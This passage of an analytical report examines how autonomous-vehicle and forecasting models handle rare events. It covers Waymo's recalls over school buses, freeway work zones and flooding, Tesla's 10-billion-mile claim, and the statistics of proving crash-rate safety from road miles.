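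Over the first two days, even the best filter reduced the typical error by only 11%, from the fixed model's 3,005 megawatts to 2,674. The model adjusted with data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, had an error of 1,984 megawatts, 34% less than the fixed model. Its advantage did not last, because Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand. Treating every day of the lockdown as a Saturday gave poor forecasts by itself, but including those forecasts in a weighted mixture of models reduced the first month's error to 2.54%.

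### Lasting shifts and momentary events

Updating helps only if the new conditions last longer than the model takes to learn about them. Suppose demand suddenly drops by a fixed amount and each day's update removes 30% of the remaining error. If the drop lasts 30 days, the average error is about 11% of what it would have been without updates. If it lasts one day, updating comes too late to improve that day's forecast and makes the next day's worse, because the model has adjusted to a change that is already over. Removing more of the error each day would speed up learning but make this overreaction larger.

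Lasting shifts in driving include month-long roadworks, a redesigned junction and a city's first winter with a robotaxi service. A company can collect examples, retrain its model and benefit while the change lasts. A child running into the road is a momentary event, lasting perhaps two seconds. The cameras may take dozens of images, but the model cannot learn from them in time because nobody knows whether its response was right until the danger has passed. The vehicle has to rely on what the model learned beforehand. Current images alone may not be enough, just as current data on a Category 5 storm were not enough for a model that had never trained on one.

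Some hazards that one vehicle encounters only briefly remain in place for the rest of the fleet. The first car to reach an oil patch has no time to learn, but a warning could help every car that arrives before someone cleans up the oil.

### What carries over to driving

The finding that carries over best is that the content of the training data can matter far more than the amount. This was the case when Zheng and colleagues replaced some scenes in a driving dataset with side-road scenes, keeping its size fixed. In both fields, average scores can hide a dangerous gap.

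Data from elsewhere is also likely to help in driving. Data on cyclones in another ocean and lockdowns in Italy improved forecasts of events missing from a model's local data. A robotaxi fleet entering a new city could similarly benefit from unusual situations recorded in other cities. But data on low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not improve forecasts of tropical cyclones, so similarity in one respect is not enough, as with hand-held and fixed stop signs.

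The curves of error against record size do not apply to driving. A heat record is a more extreme value of a quantity already in the model's training data, whereas many rare driving events are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things, which can't be placed on such a scale. The success of AI ensembles on heat records is therefore little evidence of how a driving model would handle a flagger standing in floodwater.

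Driving also lacks a full equivalent of the physics-based forecast. Equations can predict how far a car will slide on a wet road, but not whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. People on the road also react to what the vehicle does, while the weather does not react to a forecast. A forecaster who doubts an AI model's prediction of a storm five days away can compare it with other models and wait for the next run, but a vehicle two seconds from a collision has no time for either.

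## Failures that returned in deployed robotaxi fleets

Calculations of how fast driving removes risk usually assume that a fault stays fixed once engineers have repaired it. Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 can be used to test that assumption, because the company must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Three kinds of failure recurred after Waymo changed its software or operating limits: passing stopped school buses, entering closed freeway lanes and driving into floodwater.

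All three led to recalls. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, without bringing them to a garage, but in a recall it must still describe the defect and the remedy. These descriptions are the best public evidence of what went wrong, although they are Waymo's own account.

### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. A local television station showed a video of a Waymo car going around a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet had passed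 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

School districts had been counting the times Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 such passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May.

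Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars have features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. It says these features caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The failure then took this course:

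- The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
- The system wrongly calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
- Getting out of the way took precedence over waiting.
- The car drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

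This explanation may not cover every case. The Atlanta count starts in May, so any case from that spring or early summer must have had another cause. Incidents also continued after the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. Waymo believed its corrected cars handled buses better than human drivers do and refused to suspend service around schools.

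Waymo and the Austin district also jointly collected data. Waymo told The Independent that the data covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its cars' performance had improved materially since the software update. However, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count of illegal passes had risen from 19 to 24 by mid-January.

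One of the new violations, on 12 January 2026, was unusual because it followed a wrong answer from a remote human agent. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. Three human-driven cars passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people at another location advise the cars. After a fourth human-driven car had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the human-driven car behind it followed.

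NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will look for the causes of the incidents that happened after the remedy, which were most of those it had identified.

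The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of those counted came after it. The period before the fix lasted about two months if it starts when the August release reached the fleet, while the period after it may have lasted nearly a year. If there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the thirty school weeks after it, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total count is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates.

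Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, its cars have probably improved a good deal, since the Austin school district alone reported five incidents in one month of 2025. But violations do not always lead to citations, and the first known case in Waymo's recall filing did not. American schools also close for much of the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations.

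### Freeway work zones

Waymo's cars had trouble with traffic cones near freeways well before they carried passengers on freeways. *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024) reports that one night in April 2024, a Waymo car pulled over in a coned-off area by a Highway 101 on-ramp. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closure. At the time, Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human at the wheel. Driverless freeway service began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and the first failures that led to a recall came five months later.

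| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car in Phoenix drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
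| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles |

The entries for April to June come from Waymo's amended filing of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures, but the Bay Area incidents followed within a month. Waymo attributes the incidents to cars failing to recognise the work zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In a hypothetical case of the second cause, the software might steer between cones because it rates a fast vehicle closing in from behind as the greater danger.

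Waymo's new software addressed both causes. It recognized work zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a work zone. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to freeways to July, but Waymo's own date of 25 June is more reliable.

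The autumn counts come from the second recall, number 26E086, as AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports them. They are hard to match with the state's account. A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by the Associated Press in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, said that three Waymo cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The recall also lists a group of three, but on 9 November.

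Both dates can be right only if the eight incidents up to 6 November include the Burlingame cars and three other cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The DMV's date is safer to use for Burlingame because it comes directly from the regulator. The recall total is 11 either way.

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 also tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

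Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stopped driverless freeway service across the country. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to a Reuters report of 20 November in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

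### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the weather was extreme and nobody was hurt.

According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It recognized the possible hazard but responded wrongly, whereas a car that had never trained on floods might be expected to mistake the water for ordinary wet road.

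Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them drive onto flooded roads. As an immediate remedy, the company restricted the operational design domain, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did not change how the cars respond to a flooded road. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

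The interim restrictions were not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in some places because of flooding (SFist, 2026). CBS News reports that it did so in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions covered higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to floods on slower streets. Such restrictions also depend on predicting where water will collect, which is easier for a low crossing that floods every year than for a blocked drain.

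### In what sense these events were rare

School buses and roadworks are common on American roads. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the fleet also met at least 2,000 a week during the previous autumn, it had at least 17,000 encounters between mid-September and 14 November. The 12 citations would then represent at most one per 1,400 encounters, or about one per 1.4 million miles. The true failure rate must have been somewhat higher, because not every violation led to a citation.

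So the system failed rarely in a common situation. A driver or passenger would have described all 17,000 encounters as a car meeting a school bus. The few that went wrong differed in some detail that led the system to calculate that the car was in the way. If the training data had few examples with that detail, those encounters fit Koopman's definition of an edge case.

Failures this rare are easy to miss before deployment. At one failure per 1,400 encounters, a test with 100 bus encounters has a 93% chance of finding none. A large fleet can measure them quickly, though. About 4,200 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 1,400, and Waymo's cars would have that many encounters in about two weeks. Fleet driving is therefore a good way to measure this kind of fault, provided the company detects every violation, including those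 that no bus camera recorded.

Work zones are common on American freeways, but Waymo's driverless cars were new to freeways, and the company's long record on city streets contained few examples of closed ramps or lanes coned off beside fast traffic. Only the flood was rare in the everyday sense, and a fleet that operates in Texas and Georgia should still expect floods every year.

Waymo's other recall filed on 19 November is a better example of an unusual combination. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that had emerged from behind a large obstruction. Officers, cross traffic and obstructions are all common, but in this combination the car had to keep following the officer's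 signal while the officer was hidden.

### Why the failures came back

A shortage of examples probably played some part. Waymo lists failure to recognise work zones among the causes of the freeway incidents. The joint data collection in Austin covered various light patterns, and the question sent to remote assistance in January shows that the car's software was uncertain whether the bus's signals were active. More recordings of unusual lights and cones could reduce such errors. The Austin data may have taken weeks or months to help, because Waymo would first have had to retrain, test and release its software. This delayed benefit could explain the absence of citations since March, but so could several other changes.

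The evidence more strongly supports the software's priorities as a cause of the original failures. As described in all three recalls, the car had some of the right information but ranked its options badly. It stopped for a school bus and then moved to avoid obstructing the bus, or it detected floodwater and drove on slowly. If a designed rule outranks the correct response, someone has to change the rule, because more recordings of school buses will not correct it. In a learned system, the distinction between bad priorities and too few examples is less clear, because examples can also determine the priorities. Waymo traced the bad ranking in the school-bus case to a new way of predicting other road users' behavior, which may have had too few examples of buses boarding passengers.

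That case also shows that a developer can introduce new faults faster than changes in the outside world do. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared in its August 2025 software release, so the 100 million miles the fleet had driven by July could not have revealed it. Experience with old software is evidence about new software only where the two behave alike, so a mileage total accumulated over dozens of releases overstates how much the current version has been tested.

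Human error best explains the January incident, since the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. It cannot explain the first 12 citations, which Waymo attributes to software. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the remaining violations. If the causes are mixed, Waymo would have removed one fault and left others that led to the same illegal pass, so the school-bus failure would not exactly have returned. Repairs based on past failures are likely to have this result, as Koopman and colleagues warned with their pesticide paradox.

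Greater exposure contributed to the number of incidents. The number of vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls rose from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the crash rate per mile was falling. More incidents therefore do not imply worse driving, and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

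Increased exposure is a less convincing explanation for the freeway incidents. Thirteen cars entered work zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane incidents occurred in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the June remedy had cut the rate of such failures per mile to a tenth, freeway mileage would have had to grow about eightfold to produce that many. The company added freeway service in Miami and Austin, but eightfold growth in five months seems unlikely, so the remedy probably reduced the failure rate by much less than a factor of ten.

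This comparison is rough because the incidents were not independent. All 13 spring incidents happened on three dates, seven of them on the same day. Since every car runs nearly the same software, one confusing closure can cause every Waymo car that reaches it to fail. It would be equally reasonable to count each date as one failure, and three failures are too few for a reliable rate. Shared software also helps, because one good repair fixes the whole fleet.

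In Koopman's short-list world, accumulated miles reduce risk less when repairs sometimes fail. Let q be the chance that a repair works, and suppose that a failed repair leaves the fault unchanged until the fleet meets it again. The chance that a given kind of surprise remains after n miles is then exp(−qrn) instead of exp(−rn), so n miles reduce the risk only as much as qn miles would with perfect repairs. After a billion miles, the fleet would meet one surprise per 148 million miles if half of all repairs work and one per 7.4 million if a fifth work, compared with one per 22 billion if every repair works. More driving would still eventually eliminate every surprise on the list.

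If the list of hazards is too long to finish, the quality of repairs hardly matters at first because so few hazards recur. Waymo's cars meet the hazards in its three cases again and again, so these cases are poor evidence for such a list. They better support another part of the strong claim, that systems keep failing on an event after engineers have worked on it. But they show only that one or two rounds of repair were insufficient, and the school-bus record since March suggests that further rounds can help.

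### Ten billion miles at Tesla

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo and has made the most explicit prediction about how much is enough. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. He gave no calculation in his two-sentence reply to a post arguing that competitors could not catch up through simulation and limited road exposure.

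Teslarati notes that Musk's earlier figure of 6 billion miles was an estimate for worldwide regulatory approval, which is a different requirement. Some critics compare the two figures and say he has changed the target.

Tesla passed the 10-billion-mile threshold in May. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reports 10.03 billion miles driven with the company's Full Self-Driving software on, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities. The software in customers' cars was still a driver-assistance system that required the driver's full attention. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that Musk had postponed unsupervised driving in these cars to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

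Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, which had covered only about 800,000 miles by the end of February. By mid-November Tesla had launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in the same city, and the Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation one day later. It remains unclear how much of Tesla's driving was unsupervised by December 2026. The Cybercab's launch does not show that the ten billion miles had made customers' cars safe without supervision, because a taxi service can choose its streets and hours, while a private car has to go wherever its owner wants.

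Musk said that the ten billion miles were needed, which leaves room for other requirements, so passing that total without immediately releasing unsupervised cars does not strictly refute him. The total also measures distance driven with the software on, and a company need not train on every such mile. But if the miles may not be enough, and may not all be training data, the total cannot show when a system is ready.

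A threshold is also hard to reconcile with a long tail. If the tail follows a power law with a = 0.5, going from 7 billion miles, about Tesla's total in early January, to 10 billion reduces the missing mass by 16%. With a = 0.9, it falls by less than 4%. Neither curve changes abruptly at 10 billion. A threshold makes sense only if someone decides how much risk is acceptable and then estimates from the record of surprises how many miles it would take to reach that level. If the list of rare events is short, the risk does drop steeply over a fairly narrow range of miles, but Musk's description is closer to a long list.

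Waymo's experience is another reason to doubt that total mileage determines readiness. It was already running a driverless service when its fleet passed 100 million miles, a hundredth of the distance Musk specified. The comparison is imperfect because the companies differ in many other ways, such as where their cars may drive and how much they rely on maps. Supervised and driverless miles also provide different information. In a supervised Tesla, the driver can take over before a mistake becomes an incident, so the record shows the intervention but not what the car would have done next. A driverless car's record does show how the situation ends, because no one inside can intervene.

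At the rate Carscoops gives, 29 million miles a day, Tesla would add another 10 billion miles in less than a year. The most useful data it could publish then would be how often drivers still have to intervene because of problems the company has already tried to fix, and how often because of problems it has never seen.

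## What road miles can prove about rare crashes

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of road miles give only a rough idea of how often they happen.

### The bound when nothing has happened

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If such crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of a clean record is again exp(−rn). A high rate would make that record very unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5%:

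exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. At any higher rate, fewer than one fleet in 20 would drive that far without a crash.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

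This case requires the fewest miles because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the fleet is no more deadly than human drivers. The other cases require many more miles.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
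| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row is based on how much a count of random events varies, which is typically about √x for a count of x. The 95% margin is 1.96√x, which is 20% of x when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance.

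The miles needed to detect an improvement rise steeply as the improvement gets smaller. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. But a very large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect, and fleets have grown. By June 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), nearly ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take 42 years.

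### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's online Safety Impact hub compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the hub's percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

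| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo counted three crashes where 58 were expected. Three is a small count, but even the pessimistic end of its interval is an 85% reduction, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The difference must come from safer driving, from the way Waymo counts crashes or builds the benchmark, or from both.

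The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven by passenger vehicles. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because human crash rates vary so much by place. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

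Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles in 2024. A year later, with 56.7 million miles, they split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features.

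The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety described a separate analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which is good evidence that the company's counting does not explain most of the reduction.

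The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more. The rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo (2025) notes that Californian police records miss many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. But IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, so missing records can't fully explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco unless police in the two cities differ greatly in what they record.

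### Criticisms of the comparison

One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of American fatal crashes, so a careful sober driver is much safer than average. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. Those are fair reasons to use the average, but beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a good driver.

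Missing records are a bigger problem for the serious-crash figure because the count is so small. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms that someone died or had an incapacitating injury, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The count implied by Waymo's figures was already three in December 2025, so it apparently leaves this crash out. Including it would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

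The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police records do not count untouched human-driven cars either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge before it was qualified for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

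Some harm does not involve a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the crash reports that companies must file.

Other errors probably understate Waymo's advantage. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and the benchmark corrects for this only in the any-injury category. If police also miss some human crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, Waymo's advantage in those categories is larger than the table shows.

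Understanding AI also read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and other people also seemed to be at fault in most of the rest. When Waymo's cars did contribute, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. Waymo wrote the reports itself, but they are consistent with the low crash rates.

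Together, these criticisms make the exact percentages doubtful, but they fall far short of explaining the reduction in injuries on city streets. The difference in serious crashes would disappear only if Waymo had missed about 55 of them.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, but at least two of its driverless cars have been in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, an incident-tracking website for lawyers and others, lists a collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 that involved a Tesla and several other vehicles and killed one person. Boing Boing (2025) reports that in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then ran over the motorcyclist and fled.

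At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect

271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3.0 deaths

For a count of two, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Waymo's fatality rate could therefore be anywhere from 92% below the human rate to 2.4 times that rate. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have driven slightly too few miles to meet RAND's threshold of 275 million.

The expected number is probably too low. The human death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving any of its cars. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If fatal crashes are similar, the expected number rises to about 5.3, and Waymo's range runs from 95% below the human rate to 36% above it. City streets also differ from the national mix of roads, which could raise or lower the expected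 number. With any of these figures, two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

If the Tempe death were left out because the Waymo car did nothing obviously wrong, the human benchmark would also have to leave out deaths in which the driver was blameless. That would lower the expected number of deaths and increase the miles needed.

If deaths had fallen by the same 95% as serious crashes in general, Waymo should have had about 0.15 to 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would be between 1% and 3%. Waymo's cars may therefore prevent a smaller share of deaths than of serious injuries, perhaps because a car cannot do much about someone else's extreme speed or recklessness, but two crashes are too few to establish that. In a post of September 2026, Waymo called its safety data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries on the streets it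 had driven but not for deaths. On the hub itself, Waymo is more cautious and says that it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatalities.

### Why the next mile may be different

The 3/n bound assumes a constant crash rate, but Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. As the school-bus recall showed, a new release can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. If each release drove 4 million miles a week for eight weeks, it would cover 32 million miles. If no one died over that distance, the bound would be 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. The same distance is more useful for serious crashes. The human benchmark predicts 6.7 of them, so having none would show a rate at least 55% below the human benchmark.

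Waymo's recent results are reassuring. Of its total miles through June 2026, it drove 37% in the first half of that year. In those six months, the number of serious crashes expected at the human rate rose from 38 to 58, while the implied count stayed at three. With about 20 more crashes expected and none implied, the 3/n bound puts the recent rate at least 85% below the human one, assuming no recent crashes are still awaiting police reports.

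Two later crashes will probably raise the count. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that in November a speeding vehicle in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo car and pushed it into a second one, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts crashed vehicles, the Phoenix crash could count twice, which would raise the total from three to six. But Waymo drove at least another 80 million miles between the end of June and the Phoenix crash, which would raise the expected number to about 75. If no other crashes were added to the count, the reduction would still be 92%.

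Changes in where the cars drive are harder to allow for. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Denver gets plenty of snow, which is almost absent from the cities in Waymo's crash comparison. The hub also left out freeway driving because there was too little of it, so the record is not evidence that the cars are safe in the kind of freeway work zones that led to two recalls. Quartz (2026) reports a similar criticism from analysts, who note that the cars have driven only on urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance.

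If a tenth of next year's miles are in unfamiliar conditions where the crash rate is ten times higher, the overall rate nearly doubles, to 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times its old value. Waymo's expansion to new cities has not had this effect so far. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, considers the consistency of Waymo's results across cities a strength. In Atlanta, which joined the comparison in 2026, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over the first 5.4 million miles. It also reported no serious crashes where 1.2 were expected, but this is weak evidence because a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

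Statisticians can model how a car's failure rate changes as engineers update its software, instead of pooling all the miles. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) did this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public testing, counting each time a human driver took over as a failure. Deaths are too rare to show a trend the way take-overs do, and a past trend cannot predict the effect of a bad update.

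### Adding earlier evidence to the miles

A company has usually tested its system in other ways before putting it on the road. Bayesian inference combines the results of those tests with the road miles. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can justify an exact prior, and an optimistic one can make a system look safe after very little driving.

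Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed a cautious form of Bayesian inference for automated vehicles, called conservative Bayesian inference. It requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this goal". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the method then uses whichever prior fits this belief and gives the lowest confidence in the system after the test.

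*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which the method needs only 69 million fatality-free miles instead of RAND's 275 million. One starting belief that produces this figure is 90% confidence that the system's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The calculation goes as follows:

- The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate.
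- A system at the lower rate has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a system at the higher rate has a 47% chance.
- Confidence that the system is safer than human drivers is now (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

Most of that 95% confidence was already assumed at the start. With a starting confidence of 50%, the same calculation requires 273 million miles, almost as many as RAND's figure. The method therefore saves many miles only for a company that already has strong evidence of safety, including evidence about the rare events that road miles have not yet tested.

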